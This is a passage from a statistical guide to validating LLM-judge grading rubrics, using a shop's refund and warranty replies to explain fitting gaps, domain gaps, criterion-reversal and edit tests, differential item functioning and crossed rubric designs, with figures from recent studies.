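The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200.

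| Agreement falls from 90% to | Prompts needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 85% | about 680 |
| 80% | about 200 |
| 75% | about 100 |
| 70% | about 60 |

A large held-out set can't make up for a small visible one. Suppose the manager has only 50 visible prompts, with 90% agreement. That figure has a standard error of 4.2 points, so the difference between the sets has a standard error of at least 4.2 points, however many prompts are held out. Detecting a 10-point fall with 80% power requires it to be at most 3.6 points.

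These sizes assume one reply per question. Five replies to each of 40 questions give an effective sample size below 200. Rare failures also make a judge's catch rate hard to estimate precisely. If 10% of replies are bad, a set of 200 contains about 20 bad ones, and a judge that catches half of them has a catch rate of 50%, give or take 22 points. The manager can include extra replies that are likely to be bad, as long as they are added to the visible and held-out sets in the same way. Kochelka and colleagues used the same design for both of their samples, with the same balance of languages and model sizes.

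### Run the first draft on both sets

Suppose the manager ends up with 200 prompts in each set, and agreement is 92% on the visible prompts and 84% on the held-out ones. The 8-point gap may come from overfitting, but the held-out prompts may also have been harder, and the final rubric's figures alone can't rule that out.

The first draft of the rubric can serve as a control. The manager runs it on the same replies, with the same judge, at the same time as the final version. (Running it earlier would use up a look at the held-out set.)

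| Agreement with the staff | Visible refund prompts | Held-out refund prompts | Warranty prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 78% | 76% | 68% |
| Final rubric | 92% | 84% | 71% |
| Gain, in points | 14 | 8 | 3 |

The first draft already did 2 points worse on the held-out prompts, so 2 of the 8 points have nothing to do with the revisions. The other 6 are the *fitting gap*:

fitting gap = gain on visible prompts − gain on held-out prompts = 14 − 8 = 6 points

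The revisions seemed to raise agreement by 14 points, but 6 of those points came from fitting the rubric to the questions used to revise it. The other 8 carried over to other refund questions. The manager should report 84% as the rubric's agreement on refund questions.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* handles a similar problem by splitting a fall in accuracy into the parts due to tuning to the old test set, a systematic difference between the old and new images, and chance. The first two can't be separated using a single model, so the researchers compared older and newer models. When testing a rubric, the first draft serves as the older model.

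Another reason to write the first draft from the prompts alone is that the control only works if you do. A manager who reads the visible replies first will write a draft that already fits them a little, and the calculation will leave out that part of the fit.

The formula also assumes that a good revision would add the same number of points to both sets. If the held-out prompts were easy and the first draft already reached 95% on them, no revision could add 14 points, and the formula would show a fitting gap even without fitting. Comparing the share of disagreements removed helps to check for this. In the example, the revisions removed 64% of the disagreements on the visible prompts (from 22% to 8%) and 33% on the held-out prompts (from 24% to 16%), which also suggests fitting.

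The fitting gap is hard to measure precisely. Suppose the revisions corrected 16% of the verdicts on visible prompts and introduced errors in 2%, while on held-out prompts they corrected 12% and introduced errors in 4%. The net gains are 14 and 8 points, so the fitting gap is 6 points. With 200 prompts in each set, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 14 points, which is too wide to show that the revisions overfitted. An 80% chance of detecting a 6-point gap would take almost 700 prompts in each set. The 200 held-out prompts are enough to show that the revisions helped, because the interval for the 8-point gain runs from about 3 to 13 points.

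### Add prompts from a different source

Agreement falls again on warranty questions, from 84% to 71%. This further loss of 13 points is the *domain gap*.

The first draft lost 8 points between the same two sets, so the revisions account for the other 5. The revisions added 8 points on held-out refund questions but only 3 on warranty questions. Of the 14 points they added on the visible prompts, 6 were specific to those prompts, 5 extended to other refund questions but not to warranty questions, and 3 extended to both.

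The first draft's loss of 8 points is harder to interpret. Warranty replies may be harder to grade under any rubric, or the draft may contain refund criteria that don't apply to a broken kettle. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator would have to write a second rubric for warranties and compare both rubrics on both kinds of question.

*When Rubrics Backfire* reports that rubric edits that passed standard validation still lowered judges' accuracy in other domains by up to 27.9%. A shop that plans to use its rubric on warranty questions should therefore test it on warranty questions, even if the results on refund questions are good. If the shop doesn't know where it will use the rubric, 70 prompts from each of three other inboxes are probably more useful than 210 from one, because a single inbox could be unusually easy or hard.

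### Other causes of a gap

Agreement also falls for reasons other than fitting and a change of source. The causes below need different remedies, and a manager who blames the rubric for all of them will rewrite good criteria.

| Cause | What else should happen | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | The first draft and other judges also do worse. | Compare the gains, not just the final figures. |
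| Noisier reference labels | The staff also agree less with one another, or with their own earlier grades. | Have them regrade some replies from each set. |
| A failing judge | Another judge with the same rubric does better. | Run a second judge on both sets and read the disputed verdicts. |

Noisy labels can badly distort these measurements. If the staff mislabel 10% of the held-out replies at random, a judge that is right 90% of the time will agree with them on only 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The visible labels are likely to be cleaner, because the manager rechecked them whenever the judge disagreed. The first-draft control removes most of this effect, but not all. With 10% of the held-out labels wrong, a true gain of 14 points is measured as 11, so the formula would give a fitting gap of about 3 points when there is none.

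Regrading shows how noisy the labels are. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), which tests a system that answers business questions from a database, one person reviewed the test items and later judged 50 of them again without seeing the first verdicts. The verdicts matched on 46 items, and the other four were all in the same family of questions, which suggests an unclear rule rather than general carelessness. Regrading can't reveal a mistake that the person makes both times, so it is better to have a second person regrade if the shop can spare one. Having the staff regrade some visible replies unannounced, as during revision, also shows whether they have become stricter.

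A failing judge may misread even a clear criterion. One of HealthBench's shared criteria passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information. Han and Kim tested judges on a made-up response that only asked questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. Rewriting the criterion as "the response asks the user for more information" and attaching a penalty might help, but collecting more reference labels wouldn't.

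The software around the judge can also be at fault. Han and Kim found that one provider's models ignored the required output format in all 20 test requests sent as a batch, but followed it in all 20 sent individually. If a team grades its visible prompts one at a time and its held-out prompts in a batch, such a fault could look like overfitting.

Some judges also give different scores from one run to the next. When Kochelka and colleagues reran the same prompt on the same outputs, 11% of DeepSeek's scores and 9% of Kimi K3's changed. This moved their weighted kappas by only about 0.02, so it can't explain DeepSeek's much larger fall on the held-out outputs. Running the judge twice on each set takes little extra work and shows how large a difference to ignore as run-to-run variation.

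### Measured gaps for trained judges

Few studies of rubric tuning publish figures for both visible and held-out prompts. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, but they trained the judge models instead of revising a rubric. Each judge saw a question with one right and one wrong answer and had to pick the right one. Most experiments used competition-level math problems. A judge got credit only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

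The researchers then tested each judge on two sets of new answers, one to questions from the training data and the other to unseen questions from the same source. They also scored the models before training as a control, which serves the same purpose as the first draft of a rubric.

The table shows judges trained and tested on answers from stronger models. In imitation training, the judge learned to reproduce correct verdicts and explanations written by GPT-4o. The combined method also taught it to prefer GPT-4o's correct verdicts over GPT-4o's incorrect ones. The last column is the gain on seen questions minus the gain on unseen ones, calculated from the study's scores.

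| Judge | Training | Seen questions, before and after | Unseen questions, before and after | Fitting gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitation | 28.4% → 46.4% | 27.8% → 42.2% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Combined | 28.4% → 65.2% | 27.8% → 59.3% | 5.2 |
| Ministral 8B | Imitation | 28.7% → 43.3% | 29.1% → 43.9% | −0.2 |
| Ministral 8B | Combined | 28.7% → 67.3% | 29.1% → 60.9% | 6.9 |
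| Mistral 24B | Imitation | 37.7% → 50.1% | 38.0% → 47.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral 24B | Combined | 37.7% → 81.3% | 38.0% → 71.1% | 10.5 |

Before training, the two sets of questions were almost equally hard, so nearly all of the later difference comes from fitting to the seen questions. The judges that gained most from training also had the largest fitting gaps. Even so, most of the improvement carried over to unseen questions. With the combined method, Mistral 24B gained 44 points on seen questions and 33 on unseen ones.

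The gaps were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. After the combined training, Mistral 24B scored 4.5 points lower on unseen questions than on seen ones. It had already scored 0.9 points lower on them before training, which leaves a fitting gap of 3.6 points.

An evaluator who splits replies instead of prompts tests the judge on new answers to seen questions. That split would have put the best judge's accuracy at 81%, when its accuracy on new questions was 71%.

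I wouldn't use these figures to predict how much a rubric will overfit. The math judges were trained on 70,000 examples, three times over, and each problem has one correct answer, which a judge could memorize and then recognize in new responses. A page of criteria can't hold thousands of answers. But a rubric writer who sees only 50 prompts is much more easily misled by chance than someone with 70,000 examples.

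Singh and colleagues also trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On unseen math questions, the nine trained judges averaged 3.6 points lower on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker models'. The researchers conclude that these judges are not future-proof.

The three untrained models already averaged 3.5 points lower on the stronger models' answers, so those answers were probably just harder to judge. After subtracting the untrained models' difference, results for individual judges ranged from a 3.5-point loss to a 3.1-point gain. Retraining on stronger models' answers still improved accuracy on such answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so it can be worth doing even if the old training hasn't become less effective.

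### Essay questions that the scorer has never seen

Researchers who build automatic essay graders call this problem *cross-prompt scoring*. They train a system on essays that answer some questions and test it on essays that answer another. Early work in 2015 and 2016 treated each essay question as a separate domain and tried to adapt a scorer from one to the next. *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?* (2026) describes later methods, including one from 2021 that relied on handcrafted features unrelated to the topic. *Activations as Features* (2025) still describes essay scores as highly sensitive to the question and says that models often fail to generalize across questions.

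These cross-prompt tests usually keep the rubric the same. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) distinguishes them from *cross-rubric* scoring, where a system trained on grades from one rubric has to apply another. The shop's test on warranty questions is cross-prompt because its criteria stay fixed.

A recent result is much more encouraging than the older literature. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a version of Google's Gemma 3 27B trained on 480 essays about two questions from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. He tested it on 12,100 essays about eight other TOEFL questions. The model placed each essay in the low, medium or high band and matched the official band 78% of the time. Agreement on individual questions ranged from 76.8% to 80.5%, differences small enough to be chance. The model did no better on the two questions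 that were close in theme to the training questions.

This is good evidence that a scorer can handle new questions of a familiar kind. But all ten questions ask for a short argumentative essay in the same exam, so the new ones resemble the shop's held-out refund questions more than its warranty questions. There are thousands of essays but only eight new questions, and the results can't show how a scorer would do on a lab report or a poem.

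An earlier test of the same setup gave a weighted kappa of 0.828 on 360 held-out essays about the two original questions, compared with 0.702 on the eight new questions. These two figures can't be fairly compared, because the earlier test compared scores in half-point steps and the later one compared three broad bands, since the public data contain nothing finer. An essay that deserves 2.0 and gets 2.5 is only half a point off on the first scale but a whole band off on the second. The earlier version had also trained on 120 essays instead of 480. A fair comparison would group the old scores into the same three bands, use one trained version throughout, and run the untrained Gemma on both sets as a control.

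Agreement was steady across questions, but the model's accuracy within each score band also varied with the writer's language. Overall agreement was similar for German and Japanese speakers, at 76.5% and 79.1%. But the model correctly placed 92% of the Japanese speakers' essays in the official medium band and only 64% of the German speakers'. In the high band, it correctly placed 52% of the Japanese speakers' essays and 86% of the German speakers'. Within each band, the model scored speakers of European languages 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on average than speakers of East Asian languages.

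Gayed can't tell whether this is bias or a real difference in quality that the broad bands hide. Either way, comparing agreement by question would not have revealed it. The shop should break down its held-out results by kind of customer as well as kind of question.

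## Testing whether a single criterion keeps its meaning

Overall agreement can stay high on new prompts while one criterion gives wrong results, because the other criteria decide the grade. Suppose the shop's rubric has grown to ten criteria, and a reply passes if it meets at least eight. A good warranty reply asks what is wrong with the kettle, so it fails the no-questions criterion, but it meets the other nine and passes. The staff pass it too. If all the good warranty replies are like this, the judge and the staff agree on every one, even though the no-questions criterion wrongly fails each of them.

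The no-questions criterion causes harm with other replies, because a poor reply that meets seven of the remaining criteria will reach the eight it needs to pass just by asking no questions.

Checking each criterion's verdicts separately helps, but an average over all prompts can still hide a criterion's failure on one type of prompt. Suppose 90% of replies concern refunds and 10% concern warranties. If the verdicts are right for 95% of the refund replies and 20% of the warranty replies, they are right 87.5% of the time overall. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) makes a similar point about overall scores that combine easy items with items on which human raters disagree.

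A second judge costs little to run, but its agreement with the first is weak evidence that a criterion works. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three low-cost LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. On the criteria where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. Some of those errors may be mistakes in the human labels, but two judges can clearly misread a criterion in the same way.

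The first test below changes the criterion and needs no human grades. The second changes the reply and needs a few dozen grades. The third compares kinds of prompt and needs a few hundred.

### Reverse the criterion

If a criterion's meaning is reversed and the response stays the same, the verdict should flip. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with responses by Gemma and Llama. Mistral-7B reversed one criterion per conversation, and the researchers checked the rewrites by hand.

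| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
| One pass and one fail, as expected | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| Fail both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Pass both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

In nearly all the cases where the verdict should have flipped but didn't, the judge failed the response on both the criterion and its opposite. Counting both versions of each criterion, the judge failed Gemma's responses 91% of the time and Llama's 81% of the time. If the two versions are exact opposites, half of the verdicts should be fails. A judge that failed everything would never flip its verdict, so these very poor results may reflect severity as much as a failure to understand the criteria.

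The wording of a reversed criterion also affects the result. "The response recommends ibuprofen" can be reversed as "The response advises against ibuprofen" or "The response does not recommend ibuprofen". A response that never mentions ibuprofen correctly fails both the original and the first reversal, so only the second guarantees the opposite verdict. Some of the double fails could come from reversals like the first.

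Bagaria and colleagues also kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write two responses, one intended to meet it and one intended to violate it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of 493 pairs, got both wrong in 17.8%, and gave both responses the same verdict in the rest. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. This judge was plainly weak, though Mistral-7B may have written some bad pairs.

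In a third experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone, without the conversation or the response. Its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the responses, compared with 50% for guessing. Words such as "not" and "fail" were more common in the criteria that the judge marked as failed.

This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the responses. Some criteria are so demanding that almost any response will fail them, and a person could often guess which ones. But it shows why a judge's accuracy needs to be compared with that of a method that uses no input. On HelpSteer2, a collection of rated chatbot replies, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a constant prediction matched the human ratings 60% of the time, while their three LLM judges matched them 39% to 55% of the time.

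### What to expect from a stronger judge

Bagaria and colleagues used only one judge in their experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, so their flip rates are a poor guide to the judges that most evaluators would use now.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had newer judges decide whether AI agents' recorded behavior was safe under a written policy. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, GPT-5.6 Sol changed its verdict on 118 of 200 records, always from unsafe to safe. Four smaller models changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, all but one of them from unsafe to safe. The judges' verdicts clearly depended on the policy, although loosening a policy is a milder change than reversing a criterion.

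They also reacted to changes that should have made no difference. Weng and colleagues reworded the policy and had three people confirm that each new version meant the same thing. To allow for run-to-run variation, they subtracted the changes on identical reruns:

excess flips = changes after rewording − changes on an identical rerun

GPT-5.4 mini changed 6.8% of its verdicts on identical reruns and 7% to 9% after each kind of rewording, an excess of only about 1 point. Gemini 3 Flash had an excess of 7.6 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy alone produced an excess of 6 to 9 points in three of the smaller models.

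Phrasing a criterion as a negation can also change verdicts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote 12 criteria for emotional support conversations in several forms. One pair stated the same rule positively and as a negation, and another stated it as a condition and as an exception. Across six low-cost models, verdicts on short test cases differed within these pairs 3% to 10% of the time with English criteria and 4% to 24% with Korean criteria. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model, never changed its verdict between the positive and negated versions in English, but did in 3.5% of cases in Korean.

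In one case, the Korean criterion required that the counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly stated that the counselor had summarized the conversation, but then applied the rule backwards and marked the criterion as violated.

The shop can therefore test a criterion by running the judge four times on 20 or 30 replies: with the original wording, the same wording again, a paraphrase, and an exact opposite worded with as few negatives as possible. If a strong judge often gives a different verdict for the paraphrase, or the same verdict for the opposite, the wording is probably at fault. If the judge is weak, a better one is worth trying before rewriting the criterion.

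The no-questions criterion would pass this test easily, because any decent judge will flip its verdict on the kettle reply when given the opposite criterion, "The reply asks what is wrong with the item before letting the customer go ahead". Reversal shows whether the judge is applying the criterion, but we need some other measure of quality to tell whether the criterion still rewards good replies.

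### Edit the reply

A rubric can be tested against a second rubric that evaluators already trust. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) used experts' rubrics to test rubrics written by language models. Their method, *interventional transfer*, edits a response as little as possible to make it pass or fail one rubric, then scores the edited response on the other. If the two rubrics measure the same thing, the score on the other should change too.

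The result is a share of the criteria that could have moved. For edits meant to pass the first rubric, it is

gain = (criteria passed after the edit − criteria passed before) / criteria failed before

For edits meant to fail the first rubric, it is

loss = (criteria passed before the edit − criteria passed after) / criteria passed before

Gain and loss are both counted on the second rubric, which is the expert's in this example. Suppose a reply about a kettle passes 6 of the expert's 10 criteria and fails the other 4. If the reply is edited to pass every criterion in a model's rubric and then passes 7 of the expert's, the gain is (7 − 6) / 4 = 25%. If the original reply is instead edited to fail every criterion in the model's rubric and then passes only 2 of the expert's, the loss is (6 − 2) / 6 = 67%. The counts are net, so if an edit makes the reply pass two expert criteria it had failed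 and fail two it had passed, the gain is zero.

Skalnes and colleagues used 105 HealthBench questions, 15 from each of its seven themes, and the physicians' criteria for them. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote a rubric for every question without seeing any responses. GPT-5.6 Terra answered the questions and edited its own answers, and Gemini 3.8 Flash graded them by majority vote over three runs.

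| Edit to the response | Effect on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Fail every criterion in the generated rubric | The response loses 55% to 70% of the expert criteria it had passed |
| Fail every criterion in the expert rubric | It loses 40% to 65% of the generated criteria it had passed |
| Pass every criterion in the generated rubric | It gains 11% of the failed expert criteria with Opus 5's rubrics, and no significant amount with the other two |
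| Pass every criterion in the expert rubric | It gains a significant share of the failed generated criteria only with Qwen's rubrics |

A response whose score dropped sharply on one rubric also scored lower on the other, but a response that improved on the model's rubric usually didn't improve on the physicians' rubric. The standard ways of comparing rubrics did not reveal this difference. When a model rated how similar the generated criteria were to the physicians', all three generators got middling scores.

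One explanation is that the two rubrics share the obvious requirements, which a capable model already meets, and that the criteria it fails are more often specific to one rubric. There is some evidence for this. On a scale from 0 to 9, the generated criteria that responses passed had an average similarity of about 4.5 to the closest expert criterion, compared with 3.5 for those they failed.

Shorter responses may also explain part of the 55% to 70%. The edits to fail a generated rubric changed 339 words on average and left responses at 42% of their original length, while the edits to pass it changed 78 words. A response that has lost more than half its text will fail many criteria in any sensible rubric. The study has no control in which someone cuts responses to the same length without looking at a rubric, so it cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the generated criteria's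 content.

Smaller edits weaken this objection. When the researchers edited for one generated criterion at a time, failing edits left responses at 92% of their original length. Between 47% and 57% of failing edits moved no expert criterion in the expected direction, compared with 82% to 87% of passing edits. The difference persists, though failing edits still changed about twice as many words as passing edits.

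For the shop, this suggests that a rubric written by a model can help detect harmful updates. If an update makes the support replies much worse, scores on the rubric will probably fall. The rubric is only known to detect large declines, since each whole-rubric edit tried to make a response fail every criterion at once. It is a poor guide to improving replies, because a team that rewrites them to satisfy the remaining criteria may not make them any better. Opus 5's rubrics were better guides, but meeting all of their criteria still fixed only about a ninth of what the physicians found missing.

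#### Using edits to test one criterion

The shop can apply the same idea to a single criterion, using its own staff instead of the second rubric. The manager takes ten refund replies and ten warranty replies and makes two versions of each, one that passes the no-questions criterion and one that fails it. The two versions of the kettle reply differ only in whether they ask about the light. A colleague who doesn't know which criterion is being tested then picks the better reply in each pair.

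If the criterion works, the colleague will prefer the version that passes. Someone choosing at random would pick that version in at least nine of ten pairs of one kind only about 1% of the time. For refunds, the colleague will probably choose the replies that ask nothing. For warranties, the colleague should prefer the replies that fail, which would show that the criterion rewards the wrong thing there. The comparison needs no agreement figure and takes perhaps half an hour.

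The edits have to be small. If the manager deletes the question about the light and also tidies up the rest of the paragraph, the colleague may choose the edited reply because it is tidier. Running the other criteria on both versions will catch some of these side effects. It can also reveal duplicate criteria. In Skalnes and colleagues' study, making a response fail one expert criterion also made it fail at least one other criterion in the same rubric 53% of the time.

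### Compare replies of equal quality

Editing replies works well when the manager already suspects a particular criterion. To check the whole rubric for criteria that work differently on warranty questions, the shop can use a method from educational testing.

Test makers say a question has *differential item functioning* (DIF) when it is harder for one group of students than for another group with the same ability. For example, a math problem about cricket might be harder for students who have never seen the game, even if they are just as good at math. A question with DIF violates measurement invariance.

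Researchers have found a lot of DIF in tests of language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated benchmark questions with the English originals. In MGSM, a set of school math problems, an average of 48% of the questions tested were significantly easier or harder in another language than models' overall ability in that language would predict. In MMLU, which covers many subjects, the average was 32%.

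The method can be adapted to rubrics by using replies in place of students, kinds of prompt in place of groups, and the staff's overall grade in place of ability. Suppose one of the shop's criteria is "The reply says when the customer will have the money or the working item." The staff have graded 100 refund replies and 100 warranty replies, rating half of each kind good and half bad, and the judge has applied the criterion to all of them.

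| Staff's overall grade | Refund replies that pass the criterion | Warranty replies that pass the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Bad | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

The usual statistic is the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio. Odds are passes divided by fails, so they are 45/5 = 9 for good refund replies and 30/20 = 1.5 for good warranty replies, a ratio of 6. Among bad replies the ratio is about 3.9. The Mantel-Haenszel formula combines the two grades into a single ratio:

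odds ratio = Σ(a × d / n) / Σ(b × c / n)

For each grade, a and b are the refund replies that pass and fail, c and d are the warranty replies that pass and fail, and n is the total. Here that gives

(45 × 20 / 100 + 15 × 45 / 100) / (5 × 30 / 100 + 35 × 5 / 100) = 15.75 / 3.25 ≈ 4.8

Among replies with the same overall grade, the odds of passing this criterion are about 4.8 times as high for refunds as for warranties. The 95% interval, about 2.2 to 10.5, excludes 1 (no difference), so chance is an unlikely explanation if each reply answers a different question.

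Comparing replies with the same grade matters because warranty replies might be worse than refund replies. If 80 of the 100 warranty replies were bad, and the pass rates within each grade stayed the same, 20% of warranty replies would pass, compared with 60% of refund replies. Much of that gap would come from the mix of good and bad replies, and comparing within each grade removes that part of the gap.

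#### What the odds ratio leaves open

At least three explanations fit the difference, and the ratio doesn't show which is right. The shop may not know how long a repair will take until a technician has seen the kettle, so an honest reply couldn't meet the criterion. Or the model may be worse at giving dates for repairs, and the staff may have graded those replies as good because the rest was fine. Or the judge may be missing dates in an unfamiliar form, such as "two weeks after it reaches our workshop". Only the first explanation would be a fault in the criterion. The manager can find out which applies by reading the 20 good warranty replies that failed.

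The answer also depends on what counts as equal quality. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for DIF in HarmBench, a benchmark that checks whether models refuse harmful requests. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, matched on overall tendency to refuse, and found a few requests on which similar models differed by developer. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched models on narrower abilities, such as refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Models with the same overall score had different strengths, which made some requests look unfair.

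The shop has the same problem if "good" covers a wide range. If the refund replies graded "good" are excellent and the warranty replies graded "good" are barely acceptable, a sound criterion will pass more of the refund replies. Three or four grades would make a fairer comparison than two. The grades should come from the staff rather than from the rubric's total score, because the total includes the criterion under test. If most of the criteria suit refunds better, the total will also make good warranty replies look worse than they are.

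A more serious weakness is that the Mantel-Haenszel ratio can miss a criterion whose meaning has reversed. The no-questions criterion might produce these results:

| Staff's overall grade | Refund replies that ask nothing | Warranty replies that ask nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Bad | 15 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

Good replies are three times as likely to pass as bad ones on refund questions, but bad replies are four times as likely to pass as good ones on warranty questions. These differences nearly cancel out, so the combined odds ratio is 19.5 / 14.5, or about 1.3, which is not significantly different from 1. Anyone who read only the ratio would think the worst criterion in the rubric was fine, so the manager should always look at the pass rates within each grade as well.

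Testing many criteria also produces false alarms. With 20 sound criteria and the usual 5% threshold, an average of one will be flagged by chance. To limit this, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets of results without any DIF and recorded the largest statistic in each. They flagged an item only if its statistic exceeded a cutoff taken from those maximums. A team without a statistician can treat flagged criteria as candidates for the editing test.

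If the manager has held out 200 refund prompts and 200 warranty prompts to measure the fitting and domain gaps, this test needs no new grading. It reuses the staff's overall grades and the judge's verdicts on each criterion.

### Sort the faults and choose a remedy

These tests show that a criterion is failing, but the manager still has to decide what to do about it. The RIFT taxonomy, which lists nine ways rubrics fail, is a useful checklist. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts developed the taxonomy by criticizing 85 rubrics over four rounds, until they found no new kinds of fault in new rubrics. This table gives examples and remedies for the shop.

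| RIFT fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The reply is helpful." | Reword it to say what a helpful reply contains. |
| Ungrounded verification | "The refund amount is correct", when the judge can't see the order | Give the judge the order and the policy. |
| Non-atomic | "The reply gives the amount and the date." | Split it in two. |
| Rigid | "The reply has at most 120 words." | Reword it to state the purpose, or limit it to simple questions. |
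| Misaligned | Asking nothing, on warranty questions | State the scope. Remove it if it is wrong everywhere. |
| Hackable | "The reply mentions the policy at least twice." | Reword it to require a correct use of the policy, or remove it. |
| Redundant | "The reply gives the number of days" and "The reply says how long the refund takes" | Remove one. |
| Missing criteria | Nothing penalizes a rude reply. | Add a criterion. |
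| Miscalibrated weighting | Five points for a greeting and one for the right amount | Change the weights. |

Whether to reword, limit or remove a criterion depends mainly on how it fails. If verdicts change when the manager paraphrases the criterion, it needs clearer wording. If the staff prefer replies that pass it when the prompt is about refunds but not when it is about warranties, the wording may be clear, but the criterion needs a condition that limits it to refunds. If they have no preference on any kind of prompt, or prefer replies that fail it, the manager should remove it.

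Language models can't yet make this diagnosis reliably. Aich and colleagues added one kind of fault at a time to 60 expert-written rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault or say that there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognized only 18% of the rubrics without added faults as sound. A classifier that used 17 numerical measures of rubric quality identified 75% of the added faults, but it compared each faulty rubric with the original, and someone with a doubtful rubric rarely has a sound version to compare it with.

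Models also disagree about real rubrics. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) applied an earlier version of RIFT to the physicians' criteria in HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 labeled 65% of them misaligned or rigid, and a majority of five models did so for 56%. The criteria mostly agree with clinical guidelines, but a medically correct criterion can still demand more than the question calls for. The models may also be flagging criteria that are sound. They agreed little on which criteria had each fault, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the fault. The criteria a model flags are therefore best treated as candidates for testing.

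Splitting criteria that bundle several requirements is a standard repair, but it can change what a rubric measures. Dixit and Hosseini split such criteria, divided the points equally among the parts, and regraded the same responses. On the affected conversations, splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points because responses could now earn partial credit. Splitting "at least one of the following" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points because one good item no longer earned full credit. The ranking of the six models stayed the same.

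The second kind of split is often a mistake. If a kettle criterion is meant to accept a question about either the light or the switch, splitting it would penalize a reply that asks about only one. The shop should split a criterion only if a good reply needs every part.

Rewording a criterion to make it clearer may just help judges agree on the wrong reading. Han and Kim reworded the criteria that judges disagreed on most, and reworded an equal number of other criteria as a control. On all three datasets, judges agreed with people slightly less after the targeted edits than after the control edits, though chance could explain the differences. After any repair, the manager should repeat the test that exposed the fault, with replies to prompts that weren't used in the rewording.

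Criteria that nearly every reply passes are also worth keeping, even though they do not separate good replies from bad ones. In Skalnes and colleagues' experiments, the criteria that responses already passed were the ones that overlapped most with the experts' criteria and that showed a decline. For example, 99% of replies may pass "The reply promises nothing that the shop's written policy does not allow" this month. The manager should still keep that criterion, because a later update could make the model start promising things the policy does not allow, such as free kettles.

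## Separating the effects of the rubric, the prompts and the fit between them

A second rubric written for the new kind of question can show how much of a domain gap comes from the questions being harder and how much comes from the first rubric not suiting them.

### Two rubrics on two sets of prompts

Suppose Team A writes a rubric while reading replies to the 200 prompts in set A, and Team B does the same for the 200 in set B. Neither team sees the other's prompts. The staff grade all the replies without using either rubric, and one judge then applies both rubrics to both sets. This is a *crossed design*, because it pairs every rubric with every set.

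| Agreement with the staff | Set A | Set B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric A | 90% | 78% | 84% |
| Rubric B | 76% | 84% | 80% |
| Average | 83% | 81% | 82% |

The *home advantage* is how much better the rubrics do on the prompts they came from than on the other set. They average 87% on their own prompts (90% and 84%) and 77% on the other set (78% and 76%), so the home advantage is 10 points. Rubric A averages 84% across both prompt sets, 4 points more than rubric B. Set A is 2 points easier than set B, because the two rubrics average 83% on set A and 81% on set B.

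Simpler comparisons mix these effects. Rubric A loses 12 points when it moves from set A to set B, which is the home advantage plus the 2 points by which set B is harder. Rubric B loses 8 points when it moves the other way, because set A is easier. The home rubric leads by 14 points on set A and by 6 on set B. Someone who made only one of these comparisons could estimate the home advantage at anywhere from 6 to 14 points.

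Ecologists have used the same design for about a century to test whether plants are adapted to where they live. They grow plants from several places in each of those places. *A practical guide to measuring local adaptation* (Blanquart, Kaltz and colleagues, 2013) shows that comparing one population at home and away confuses adaptation with the quality of the site. Comparing local with foreign plants at one site confuses adaptation with the general quality of the plants. Comparing the average of all the home combinations with the average of all the away combinations removes both problems.

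The calculation assumes that both rubrics have the same home advantage. If they don't, 10 points is still the average of the two, but the other figures may be misleading. The same four percentages would result if the rubrics were equally good in general, set B were easier by 2 points, and the home advantage were 14 points for rubric A and 6 for rubric B. Testing both rubrics on a third set of prompts, unread by either team and equally similar to both teams' sets, would help to show whether rubric A is better. It should lead by about 4 points there if it is, and the two should tie if they are equally good.

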